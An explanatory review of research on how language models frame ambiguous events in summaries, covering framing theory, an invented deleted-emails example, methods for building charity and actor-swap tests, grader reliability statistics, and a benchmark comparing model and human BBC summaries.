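# Measuring how language models frame ambiguous events when they summarise them

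## What does it mean for a summary to frame an ambiguous event?

Framing is the selection, emphasis and wording that make one interpretation of an event stand out more than others. Scholars of news and politics have studied it for about fifty years. Language models now write many of the summaries that people read, and computer scientists have begun to measure framing in those summaries. Framing matters most when an event is ambiguous, meaning that the agreed facts support at least two interpretations of what someone did, why, or who is responsible. A summary has little space, and its writer, whether a person or a model, has to divide that space between the interpretations.

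Take an invented case. An official deletes a folder of emails. Two days later the government announces an inquiry. The official calls the deletion routine. A colleague says she knew the inquiry was coming. Nobody has established anything more. All three of these summaries are accurate:

- Charitable: "An official cleared out a folder of emails, a step she describes as routine, two days before the government announced an inquiry."
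- Uncharitable: "Two days before the government announced an inquiry, an official wiped a folder of emails; a colleague says she knew the inquiry was coming."
- Open: "An official deleted a folder of emails two days before the government announced an inquiry; she calls this routine, a colleague says she knew the inquiry was coming, and no evidence so far settles her motive."

A charitable reading gives the actor a benign motive, a justification or less blame, and an uncharitable one does the opposite. An open summary reports the competing readings, or the missing evidence, without settling on a reading.

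The verbs are the easiest difference to spot, since "clear out" suggests tidying and "wipe" suggests destroying evidence. Order matters too. The uncharitable sentence begins with the inquiry, so the reader is already looking for a connection when the deletion is mentioned, while the charitable sentence puts the inquiry at the end, where it seems coincidental. Omission probably has the largest effect. Each of the two leaning sentences leaves out one person's account, and restoring the colleague's remark would make the charitable sentence much less charitable. Attribution keeps both sentences honest. Without "a colleague says", the uncharitable sentence would state as fact that the official knew, which nobody has established, making it an unsupported claim as well as a frame. Even the open sentence involves a choice, since placing the colleague's account after the official's gives it some extra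 weight.

A writer can make several of these changes without altering any facts. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) had a model rewrite 60 news articles nine ways each, changing either the evaluative words, the prominence of actors and sources, or the order, without adding or dropping facts. Three other language models then tried to identify the change and write a minimally framed version. Their rewrites kept most of the facts (about 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1) but reversed only 4 to 7 percent of the recorded edits. Changes of order were the hardest to undo, with only 1 to 4 percent reversed. The test was hard because the models never saw the original and an article has more than one defensible order. The study also used whole articles, not summaries.

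### Selection and salience

Much of this research starts from the political communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing as selection and salience (*Framing*, 1993). A writer picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them "more noticeable, meaningful, or memorable to audiences", for instance by placing them early or repeating them. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, in which a foreign civil war was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral judgement and American support for the other side was the remedy.

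The deleted emails fit the same scheme. On one reading, the problem is an untidy mailbox, the cause is habit, nobody did wrong, and the remedy is at most a clearer record-keeping policy. On the other, the problem is obstruction, the cause is advance knowledge, the official is to blame, and someone should try to recover the folder. Few texts state all four parts. The uncharitable sentence above, for example, contains no moral judgement, but most readers will supply one.

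Entman considered what a text omits as important as what it includes, and he doubted that the usual rules of objective reporting are enough for balance. A journalist can follow them, scatter a few opposing facts through the story, and still leave one interpretation dominant. For Entman, balance means making two or more interpretations equally easy for an inattentive reader to pick up. This is a demanding standard for an open summary, and adding "which she denies" at the end would not meet it.

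The word "frame" came into the social sciences largely through the sociologist Erving Goffman's book *Frame Analysis* (1974). Persson (2019), in *Framing Social Interaction*, presents the book's leading question as "what is it that's going on here?" Goffman was interested in how people organise what they see into a definite kind of situation. Somebody walking past the official's desk that afternoon might have seen a woman tidying up or a woman destroying evidence, and would have noticed different details in each case. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls this a frame in thought and contrasts it with a frame in communication, which lies in a speaker's words and presentation. Work on model summaries concerns frames in communication, so a researcher can find a frame in a text without deciding whether the model intended anything by it. Entman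 warned, however, that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on its audience.

Frames in communication come in two types. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) describes an equivalence frame as the same information in logically equivalent words, such as "two-thirds of voters support the policy" and "one-third oppose it". An emphasis frame draws attention to a particular aspect of an issue, such as the moral harm of homelessness or its cost to the emergency services. Druckman recounts the best-known demonstration of equivalence framing, an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 people. In one group, 72 percent chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving everyone. A second group saw the same options described in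 terms of deaths, and 78 percent chose a one-third chance that nobody would die over the certain death of 400 people.

In the email case, "she deleted the folder two days before the announcement" and "the announcement came two days after she deleted the folder" are equivalent. Leaving out the colleague is emphasis framing. Replacing "deleted" with "wiped" falls between the two, because the act is the same but "wiped" suggests thoroughness. Strict equivalence is rarer than it looks. Brugman notes that a speaker who chooses to mention the one-third who oppose a policy may reveal which side they are on.

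Summarising is mostly a matter of emphasis, since a one-sentence summary of a long report leaves out nearly all of it. *NeuS* (2022), a paper on writing neutral summaries from several news reports, distinguishes informational framing bias, a slanted selection of information, from lexical framing bias, a sensational or misleading style. According to the annotations in *In Plain Sight* (2019), informational bias is much more common than lexical bias in human-written news, and almost half of it (48.7 percent) appears in quotations. A reporter can keep her own words neutral and still slant a story by quoting an opinionated source. A summary that quoted only one person's account of an ambiguous event would have the same effect.

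### What happened, why, and who is to blame

The email case is uncertain in three respects, and evidence that settles one may leave the others open. The first is what happened, including whether the folder held anything the inquiry would want and whether copies survive. The second is why the official acted, and judging her reasons is called motive attribution. The third is who is to blame, which can remain uncertain even when the first two are settled. For example, if she was following a deletion schedule that her department should have suspended, everyone might agree on what she did and why but still argue over whether she or her superior was at fault.

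The colleague's remark shows how easily a reader can move from one of these to another. If true, it establishes that the official knew about the inquiry, but not that she deleted the emails because of it; she may have known and cleared the folder on its usual date. The uncharitable sentence only mentions her knowledge alongside the deletion, and the reader infers the causal link. Entman's problem definition, causal diagnosis and moral judgement correspond roughly to what, why and blame, although his causes include social forces as well as personal motives.

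### Accurate and still framed

An automatic check of a summary's accuracy typically breaks the summary into separate claims and looks for support for each one in the source. All three email sentences would pass. The charitable one omits the colleague's remark, but the check would miss this because it tests only the claims a summary makes. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, make the general point that an account can mislead through selection even if every statement in it is true. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the account with other selections of facts the writer could have made.

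*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2026) gives two real summaries of one BBC article. The human-written summary cites a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat in burgers and sausages sold in South Africa. The model's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Both can be compatible with the facts, but the model's version adds a judgement and omits the study. The model also describes the products as meat "that contain animals", a different kind of failure that complicates the comparison.

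*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) describes a larger test that tried to count distortions that survive fact checking. Three small commercial models turned about 2,000 news articles into summaries and also into stories told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a neighbour or a neutral observer. The two models that had not written a given text judged whether it changed who did what to whom. For example, "the army burned the village" might become "the village burned", which omits the army without contradicting the source, or a death from shelling might become a death during shelling. Leaving aside articles on neutral topics such as trade and sport, 562 stories contained nothing that contradicted the source. In 34 percent of those, at least one judge still found a distortion of responsibility. Both judges found one in only 27 stories, about 5 percent,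 so the true rate is uncertain.

Those texts were stories, and such distortions were rare in the summaries, where both judges found one in only 0.4 percent of cases. Summaries dropped the attribution of claims and left out content more often than stories did. Part of that difference comes from the scoring rules, which let judges excuse an omission in a story as natural for its narrator but never one in a summary. Still, these two faults would do the most damage to a one-sentence account of the deleted emails.

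Correcting the facts in a summary can also change its framing by accident. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns of this in financial news, where a heavy-handed correction might turn an earnings surprise into a regulatory risk even though each fact is still supported.

### Charity and political slant

Charity in this context means leniency toward an actor. Political slant means a lean toward the left or the right, and a study of one may provide no information about the other. Lai and colleagues measured slant by giving models left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same issue, asking a question about the issue, and tracing which articles the slanted facts in the answer came from. The task was question answering, which is closely related to summarising. A summary of a tax bill could lean left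 by this kind of measure even when nobody's motives are in doubt.

A model's summaries might present every official's claim that a deletion of emails was routine as true, whatever her party. That model would have a strong charitable lean but no political slant, and a test that compared only parties would rate it as neutral. Another model's summaries might present the claim as true for one party's officials and doubtful for the other's, which would make its charity a political slant too. A tester can distinguish the two cases with an actor swap, which means changing only who deleted the emails and comparing the summaries.

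Park and colleagues came closer to measuring charity, though they studied stories. Of the distortions that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction, 67 percent reduced the perpetrator's responsibility. Neutral observers were the most lenient narrators, with 35 distortions that reduced responsibility and 2 that increased it. Bereaved relatives had 30 that reduced it and 44 that increased it. These counts don't involve political parties. However, the judges disagreed on about two-thirds of the accountability judgements that involved a perpetrator, so the result is tentative.

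In philosophy, the "principle of charity" is instead a rule for working out what a speaker means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* traces it from W. V. O. Quine to Davidson and describes it as interpreting speakers as holding true beliefs wherever that is plausible. An interpreter could apply it fully to the official, understand exactly what she means by "routine", and still conclude that she is lying.

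### How a language model comes to write a summary

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. When a user asks for a summary, the model continues from the article and the request. Many current models first generate working notes in the same way. A few token choices can therefore frame an event. Once the sentence has begun with "Two days before", the inquiry comes first, and a few tokens later the choice is between "cleared out", "deleted" and "wiped".

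The probabilities come from two stages of training. The first produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text. It learns from a very large collection of text, and so picks up how reporters, lawyers and forum users write about officials who delete things. Given an article, it may continue with a summary, a reader's comment or a second article. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good responses and on ratings of its own responses by people or other models, and the kinds of response that score well become more probable. Either stage could produce a lean. For example, the base model might repeat the suspicion common in political news, and raters who dislike accusations against individuals might push the assistant toward the official's own account.

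A user who types only "summarise this" hasn't asked for a particular reading of the event, but the model still has to use some verb for what the official did. The model's default frame is the reading it tends to give when the user doesn't ask for one.

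## How do you build a test that reveals a default reading?

A tester needs many summaries to find a model's default reading, because the same model might word each one differently. The test also needs events that really are ambiguous, prompts that don't hint at an answer, and something to compare the results with. The tester chooses the events, writes or selects the source texts, words the prompt, samples repeatedly, grades the summaries and compares them. The closest published tests measured something other than charity, usually gender bias or political stance, so their methods are more useful here than their findings.

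### Events and source texts

An event belongs in the test only if people disagree about it. A tester can check this by showing the source text to a few dozen readers and asking what the official was probably doing, with "can't tell" as one of the answers. If nearly everyone thinks she was hiding something, a model that summarises the event uncharitably may just be following the evidence. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) faced a similar problem. It collected 212 political issues from people's real conversations with chatbots and had eight models write essays, poems and other texts about them, though not summaries. About 25 of the issues, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, concern crime or hateful ideology, and few people would object if a model were consistently negative about them. Pooling them with contested issues would make the models look more opinionated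 than they are.

It also helps to write a second version of each event that resolves the ambiguity, for instance by adding a log showing that software empties the folder every month. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a widely used set of short scenarios about stereotypes, pairs an ambiguous version, where the right answer is "unknown", with a version that supplies the missing fact. A model that still writes a summary suggesting wrongdoing after reading the log is misreading the text rather than filling a gap with its default reading.

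Real news articles are already framed, so using them as source texts can badly mislead a tester. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) showed this in a study of gender bias in summaries by seven models of the time. Steen and Markert first counted the gendered words in two standard collections of news articles. Male words made up 62 percent of the total in one and 74 percent in the other. Articles that mentioned mostly men were often about sport, and those that mentioned mostly women were often about family.

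They then scored some toy summarisers whose biases they knew, on a scale where 0 means no bias. One picked three sentences at random. Another ignored gender but took more sentences from sports articles than from family articles. A third was deliberately sexist, and picked sentences with male words from sports articles and sentences with female words from family articles. In the first collection, when the baseline was an equal share of men and women, the random program scored 0.15, the topic-based one 0.26 and the sexist one 0.02, so the sexist program appeared the least biased. Using the proportions in the articles themselves as the baseline brought the random program down to 0.02, but the topic-based one (0.14) still appeared more biased than the sexist one (0.10).

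The same thing could easily happen with charity. If newspapers write more suspiciously about one party's officials, a model that repeats the newspapers faithfully will show a gap between the parties that comes entirely from the newspapers.

Steen and Markert got cleaner inputs by altering real articles by rule. They started from 683 newswire articles in which annotators had marked every reference to each person, then changed first names, pronouns and titles to make 20 versions of each article. They decided against selecting a balanced subset of existing articles, which requires knowing in advance which biases to balance, and against having a language model write new articles, which would introduce the model's own biases. On the altered articles, the models they tested showed almost no gender preference in which people they mentioned, although the people they made up or misnamed were mostly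 men.

A score near zero can also mean that the test can't detect a slant. To rule this out, Steen and Markert told one model to focus on the women in the text, and its score on one measure rose from 0.04 to 0.71. A test of how charitably a model reads events should include the same kind of check, in which the model is explicitly asked for a suspicious summary to confirm that the score changes.

When articles were altered, the models sometimes recognised the original event and put the original name back. Invented events avoid this problem but may seem implausible. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) had models analyse hypothetical future conflicts between real countries. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 percent of the main pairs. A tester should count such responses separately, because rejecting the premise is neither a charitable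 nor an uncharitable reading.

Any source text should give the official and her colleague similar space, and the colleague's account should come first in half the copies. Otherwise, a model's tendency to favour whichever account comes first will look like a bias for or against officials.

### The prompt and the samples

A prompt such as "summarise the scandal" suggests a reading. Röttger and colleagues took their prompts from real requests for writing help and had annotators remove anything that suggested a stance but keep everything else, including spelling mistakes. A request for "a positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about whatever issue the researchers inserted. They combined the resulting 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each in neutral, positive and negative wordings, to make 2.49 million prompts. Their experiments used a sample of 1,000 templates.

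Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, avoided the problem of how to word the prompt by using the summary features built into three web browsers. This is about as close to a real default as a test can get, but an outsider can't separate the model's tendencies from the effects of any instructions the browser company has added.

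A single neutral wording isn't enough, because harmless changes can alter the result. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports an experiment that gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, in 14 languages. Language, phrasing and answer format all shifted the results, and a single run gave an unreliable estimate of a model's position. However, *MillStone* (2025) cites earlier work in which large models gave consistent value judgements across languages, paraphrases and question types, and were at times more consistent than people. Averaging over many wordings takes little effort, so a tester should probably do it regardless. The tester should also vary the requested length, since a one-sentence limit can leave no room for the second account and make a model look more decided than it would in a paragraph.

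Each prompt also needs several responses. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most probable next token. At temperature 0 it always picks that token, so a model that gave "cleared out" a slightly higher probability than "wiped" could write "cleared out" every time and appear completely one-sided. Röttger and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and drew five responses per prompt.

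They counted a model as having a clear default on an issue if at least half of its responses took the same stance. Every model had one on at least 70 percent of the issues by that rule. This is less alarming than it sounds, because "neutral" counted as a stance. GPT-4o-mini had a clear default on 180 of the 212 issues. It leaned to one side on 111 of those and was neutral on the other 69, which would correspond to an open summary in a summary test.

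### Forced choice, ratings and free text

A quicker test is to skip the summaries and ask the model about the event directly. A forced-choice question would be "Was the deletion routine or a cover-up?", with only those two answers allowed. A rating scale would ask how far the model agrees, from 1 to 5, that the official was hiding evidence. Both are easy to score. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) defends two-way choices on the grounds that models use the middle of a scale inconsistently and may choose it without engaging with the question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compromises by using a five-point scale for comparability and repeating part of the study in free text, which is closer to how people use assistants and avoids a tendency to agree with any statement presented.

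The formats give conflicting results. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put the same BBQ questions to three small models as multiple choice, as ratings and as open questions. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice, even though "undetermined" was an available answer, and the least biased in free text. On the rating scales, many strong answers in opposite directions averaged out to near zero. The models declined to pick anyone more often in free text, but some of that difference may come from the grading, because the model that labelled the responses put refusals and vague answers in the same category as a clear "unknown".

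Larger models show the mismatch as well. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, turned BBQ scenarios into story openings about "one" person and "the other", and had ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, continue them. A model's bias in multiple choice did not correlate positively with its bias in stories. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, had found a similar mismatch in seven models. The model that scored least biased on short artificial tests was no more likely than chance to be the least biased at writing bedtime stories, user profiles or language exercises. Results on those three writing tasks were also largely unrelated to each other, so a lean in essays or stories may not appear in summaries.

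*The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that test format may explain the political lean that many studies report. Forced-choice questionnaires leave no room for balance, and when its researchers gave a model open-ended sentence beginnings, the model tended to list several perspectives. But Röttger and colleagues found a lean in free writing too, so format can't fully explain it, at least for the models they tested, which date from 2024. On 20 issues for which they had figures on US voters, with positions scored from -1 to +1, the models were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

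None of these studies measured how charitably models interpret events, but the same mechanism would apply to the deleted emails. A model that would normally report both accounts has to pick one when the question allows only two answers. Its answer is evidence of what it guesses when forced to choose, so a test of how models summarise has to ask them for summaries.

### What to compare the summaries with

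A summary leans only relative to some reference point, and the choice of reference point limits what the test can show.

Comparing a summary with its source text shows what the model changed but not whether the source was fair, so a faithful summary of an accusing article counts as having no lean. It is also hard to interpret why a model changes some articles more than others. Xia and colleagues found that the browsers neutralised 41.2 percent of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6 percent of those hostile to them. After reading examples, they concluded that this gap may come from differences in how the articles express the two attitudes, rather than from bias.

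Pastorino and Moosavi used a human summary of the same article as their baseline, which shows how another writer handled the same facts in a similar amount of space. But that writer had their own habits and followed an employer's house style, so a difference between the two summaries doesn't show which one is slanted. Several human summaries of each article would be a better baseline than one.

Testers can also collect human judgements of the event itself. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a study that gave models the same short scenarios as survey respondents, in nearly the same words, and reversed the labels on the rating scale as a check. A comparison like that shows whether a model is more lenient than a particular group of people, but the group may itself be too suspicious or too trusting. People's judgements may also differ from the summaries they would write, since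 somebody who privately suspects the official might still write a summary that leaves the question open.

The best reference point for detecting unequal treatment is the same text with the actors swapped. Both versions then share any slant in the source's wording, though the swap won't detect a lean that applies to every official. Two long responses will also differ somewhat in any case, so Abboud and colleagues measured how much responses changed when they reworded only the prompt's opening sentence. On a 15-point scale of disparity, swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that baseline for countries in conflict or political tension, and 0.57 for the control pairs, which were fictional countries and real ones without recent conflicts. They also point out that a real name carries historical associations, so a swap can detect different treatment but can't explain it.

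Those control pairs are uncontested control cases, which show how much apparent lean the procedure produces when the event leaves little room for interpretation. The version of the email story with the monthly deletion log would serve the same purpose. A clean result on these cases means that the measurement is steady, but it isn't direct evidence about ambiguous events.

The test has no reference point for the true motive, because neither human readers nor the journalist knows why the official deleted the folder. A tester who invents the event can decide on a motive, but a summary isn't wrong for omitting something its source never mentioned. The scores therefore show which way a model's readings lean and how consistently, but not whether they are accurate.

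### The charity score and the actor gap

Suppose a grader has labelled every summary as charitable, uncharitable or open. A simple charity score is

(charitable summaries − uncharitable summaries) / all summaries

The score runs from -1, if every summary is uncharitable, to +1, if every summary is charitable. Röttger and colleagues scored stance the same way, as the share of responses in favour of an issue minus the share against it.

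Suppose a model summarises the email story 100 times with an official from party A and 100 times with an official from party B. For A's official, 50 summaries are charitable, 20 uncharitable and 30 open, so the score is (50 − 20) / 100 = +0.30. For B's official, 30 are charitable, 40 uncharitable and 30 open, so the score is (30 − 40) / 100 = −0.10. The average lean is the mean of the two scores, +0.10. The actor gap is the difference between them, 0.40.

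The average lean, the actor gap and the share of open summaries are separate findings, and none can be calculated from the other two. In this table, W is the model from the example, and all four models are invented. Counts are listed in the order charitable, uncharitable, open.

| Model | Party A's official | Party B's official | Average lean | Actor gap | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50, 20, 30 | 30, 40, 30 | +0.10 | 0.40 | 30% |
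| X | 40, 30, 30 | 40, 30, 30 | +0.10 | 0 | 30% |
| Y | 10, 0, 90 | 10, 0, 90 | +0.10 | 0 | 90% |
| Z | 40, 20, 40 | 20, 40, 40 | 0 | 0.40 | 40% |

W, X and Y have the same average lean, but only W treats the parties differently. Z has no average lean but is as partisan as W. X and Y have identical leans and gaps, even though 70 percent of X's summaries take a side and almost none of Y's do. Jin and colleagues reported neutrality and bias separately for this reason. They found that a model with more neutral stories did not always have a lower bias score.

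If the 200 summaries by model W were independent draws, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 0.22 for the actor gap and 0.11 for the average lean. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap of 0.40, but it could explain the lean of +0.10. These margins apply only to this one story. To generalise to other ambiguous events, a tester needs many events and has to treat each event, with all its summaries, as a single unit when calculating the uncertainty. Abboud and colleagues did this with their scenario templates.

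### Checking the grader

All of these numbers depend on whoever assigned the labels. The usual check is to have two graders label the same summaries and see how often they agree. Raw agreement is flattering, though, because two graders who labelled at random would still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the formula as

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

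where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

In another invented example, two graders label 100 summaries and agree on 80. Each labels 40 charitable, 30 uncharitable and 30 open. By chance, they would both choose "charitable" 16 percent of the time (0.40 × 0.40) and each of the other two labels 9 percent of the time (0.30 × 0.30), for a total of 34 percent. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.70.

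If each grader instead calls 90 summaries open, 5 charitable and 5 uncharitable, again with 80 agreements, chance agreement rises to 81.5 percent and kappa falls to about -0.08. With these counts, all 80 agreements must be on open summaries, so the graders never agreed that a summary leaned. The low kappa would be a real warning in a charity test, because the rare labels produce the score. Some researchers regard a low kappa in such lopsided data as misleading. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that human annotators agreed 92.6 percent of the time with a kappa of only 0.067, and adds a different statistic that adjusts for the dominance of one label. The full table of who labelled what is more useful than either statistic alone.

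Even high agreement between graders doesn't prove that they are measuring charity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes a stricter check for language models that act as graders. The verdict should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the quality being graded, and change after a small edit that does. For the email summaries, replacing "two days before" with "48 hours before" shouldn't change the label, but deleting the colleague's account should. Two graders may also disagree without either being wrong. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) makes this point about accuracy, because a summary can have one plausible interpretation that fits the source and another that doesn't. For example, "She says it was routine" could report the official's defence or cast doubt on it.

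Grader errors also distort the counts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a grader that recognises 90 percent of the responses with some property but wrongly credits 30 percent of the rest with it. If 20 of 100 summaries were charitable, that grader would count 42 as charitable, 18 correctly and 24 by mistake. A tester who knows both rates from a human-labelled sample can calculate the true proportion as (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.20.

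Grader errors distort the size of the actor gap even when they are the same for both officials, and when they differ between the officials they can create a gap where none exists or reverse a real one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a system's true pass rate improves by 2 percentage points, but the measured rate falls by 0.25 points because the grader recognises 90 percent of the old version's successes and only 87 percent of the new version's. A grader that was slightly less likely to recognise a charitable reading of party B's official would distort the actor gap in the same way. The tester can hide the names from the grader as a precaution. When Abboud and colleagues did this with countries, their main grader's scores barely changed. Other details can still reveal who an official is, so the tester should also estimate the grader's error rates separately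 for each actor.

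## Do model summaries add a frame that human summaries lack?

In the first large benchmark to compare model and human summaries, several of the larger language models framed BBC news stories more often than the people who summarised the same stories, although many of the human summaries had a frame too. All of those models predate 2025. The benchmark counts only whether a frame is present, so a charitable summary and an uncharitable one score the same.

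### From topic models to language-model graders

Early software for studying framing relied mostly on topic models, which sort documents into themes by finding words that tend to occur together. *Decoding News Narratives* (Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi, 2024) points out that these models are good at finding what a text discusses but offer little insight into how the text frames it. A topic model would put all three summaries of the deleted emails under the same theme.

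Researchers needed labelled examples to train software to recognise frames. For *The Media Frames Corpus* (2015), Card, Boydstun and colleagues had 19 undergraduates read thousands of American newspaper articles about immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. The students highlighted passages that fitted any of 15 "framing dimensions", such as economics, morality, legality and public opinion, and chose a main frame for each article. The corpus later grew to over 32,000 articles, according to *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025).

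The students often disagreed. Two of them marked the same economic passages in a Denver Post editorial on immigration, but one labelled the opening paragraph as policy prescription and the other as public opinion. Later in the project, pairs who had chosen different main frames met to discuss them, and some still couldn't agree. Card and colleagues kept these disagreements in the data because the disagreements show how differently readers can interpret the same text.

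The 15 dimensions suit policy debates better than questions about someone's conduct. Both leaning email summaries would probably count as "political" or "legality", because the labels describe the kind of consideration a text raises, not the conclusion it suggests. Pastorino and colleagues cite a similar criticism, that the corpus mixes up topics and frames.

A model trained on one subject also did worse on others. Pastorino and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) FLAN-T5 Large, a fairly small model, on headlines about gun violence. It correctly labelled 79 percent of new gun-violence headlines, but only 69 percent of 157 headlines on mixed subjects. GPT-4, with eight examples in its prompt and no extra training, correctly labelled 80 percent of the mixed set.

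GPT-4 also had weaknesses as a grader. Its F1 score, which combines missed frames and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 65 to 47 when the researchers reworded the prompt. It also tended to mistake emotion for framing, flagging the headline "This list of lives lost in mass shootings grows longer" because the words evoke sadness. On 134 headlines that the researchers considered debatable, GPT-4 matched the existing label only 20 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent on 134 clear ones. Random guessing would have matched about half, so GPT-4 disagreed with the labels systematically. The researchers thought some of the existing labels were wrong. Whichever was right, so much disagreement on debatable headlines is a problem for a test built on ambiguous events.

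The three models in Liu's study of rewritten articles also identified the direction of a change in framing less accurately when the change was weak.

### Counting frames in 15,499 summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi built their benchmark, Frame In, Frame Out (revised in May 2026), from XSum, a collection of BBC articles that each come with a one-sentence human summary. They gathered 15,499 summaries that 27 systems had written for two earlier studies. The systems range from small models such as BART and T5 to GPT-4, Claude and Llama. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) then labelled each summary "framed" or "not framed" by majority vote. A summary counts as framed if it presents the article through an identifiable interpretive lens.

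An expert in linguistics labelled 320 of the model-written summaries as a check, and consulted a second expert when unsure. The jury and the experts agreed with a kappa of 0.616, which is well above chance but leaves plenty of errors. The experts found a frame in 77.8 percent of the summaries that the jury had flagged and in 16.3 percent of those it had passed. Pastorino and Moosavi use these two figures as weights:

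framing rate = (0.778 × flagged summaries + 0.163 × unflagged summaries) / all summaries

If the jury flags 600 of a system's 1,000 summaries, the corrected rate is (0.778 × 600 + 0.163 × 400) / 1,000, or 53.2 percent.

The corrected rate always falls between 16.3 and 77.8 percent, so even a system that wrote only neutral summaries would score at least 16.3 percent. The formula also shrinks differences between systems, turning a 10-point gap in the jury's counts into a gap of about 6 points. It can't change the order of the systems, so it is odd that Pastorino and Moosavi mention small changes of rank between their corrected and uncorrected figures.

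The two weights also depend on how common frames were among the 320 expert-labelled summaries, so the benchmark's formula pulls every system toward the average of that sample. Suppose a jury catches 80 percent of framed summaries and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. If half of the expert-labelled summaries are framed, the weights are 0.80 and 0.20, close to the real ones. For a system that frames only 10 percent of its summaries, the jury flags 26 of every 100 (8 correctly and 18 by mistake), and the formula gives 0.26 × 0.80 + 0.74 × 0.20, or about 36 percent. Correcting with the jury's two error rates instead would recover the true 10 percent. If those error rates are the same for every system, the real gaps between systems are larger than the reported ones.

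That condition is uncertain because the same weights apply to every system and every topic, and they rest on an average of only 12 expert labels per system. They also apply to the human summaries, although the experts labelled only summaries by models. If the jury flags an AI assistant's typical style more readily than a BBC journalist's, the models will look worse than they are, and nobody has checked for this bias. The jury's prompt comes from Pastorino and colleagues' earlier work on headlines, where the unframed examples in the mixed set came partly from the BBC. If that set influenced the choice of prompt, the jury may be slightly less likely to flag BBC prose.

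### Which systems framed more than people

Across six topics, human summaries had the highest framing rate for political news, at about 53 percent, and the lowest for health and science, at 31 percent. If we work backwards through the formula, the jury must have flagged about 60 percent of the political summaries and 24 percent of the health and science ones. So the human summaries are not a neutral standard, especially in politics.

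Many of the larger models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, exceeded the human rates. Nearly all of them did so in political news, and many did in health and science too, where readers might expect a plain report of the findings. Smaller models such as BART often fell below the human rates, but Pastorino and Moosavi warn against reading this as neutrality, because small models often write poor summaries and a garbled sentence may be too incoherent to have a frame.

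Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Within a model family, such as the different sizes of T5, the larger models tended to have slightly lower framing rates, with a correlation of −0.44. Framing can still rise with size across all systems if newer families are both larger and more prone to framing. For example, suppose every model in an older family has a rate near 35 percent and every model in a newer, larger family has a rate near 55 percent. Size and framing will then rise together across the whole set, even if the biggest model in each family is a few points below the smaller ones. Pastorino and Moosavi conclude that the way developers train a model, and the data they use, may matter more than its size.

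Their result on fine-tuning fits this. Models fine-tuned on XSum had framing rates between 8 and 19 percentage points lower than their base counterparts. The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of examples of how the BBC condenses a story into one sentence. An off-the-shelf assistant has not had this specialised training, and may add a phrase about why the story matters.

Length may explain a little of the gap, since framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83. Both averages are surprisingly long for a collection built around one-sentence summaries. The correlation between length and framing was only about 0.19, so length can't explain much, but holding it constant would make the comparison more convincing.

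These rates describe older models and may not hold for current ones. Pastorino and Moosavi took the summaries from collections published in 2024, and developers have since replaced the large models in them several times. Rerunning the benchmark on current models would take little work, since the articles, the human summaries and the jury's method already exist.

The benchmark's main limitation for a study of charity is that its label doesn't record which way a frame leans, and new models wouldn't fix that. The charitable and uncharitable email summaries could both count as framed. A model that always excused officials and a model that always accused them could both reach the maximum of 77.8 percent. Measuring charity would require adding a label for direction and checking the jury again, because a grader that can detect a frame may still misjudge its direction.

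### Detecting what a summary leaves out

Pastorino and Moosavi include selective omission in their definition of framing, but they describe a jury that labels summaries and do not mention showing it the articles. A grader that reads only the charitable email summary cannot tell that the summary omits the colleague's account.

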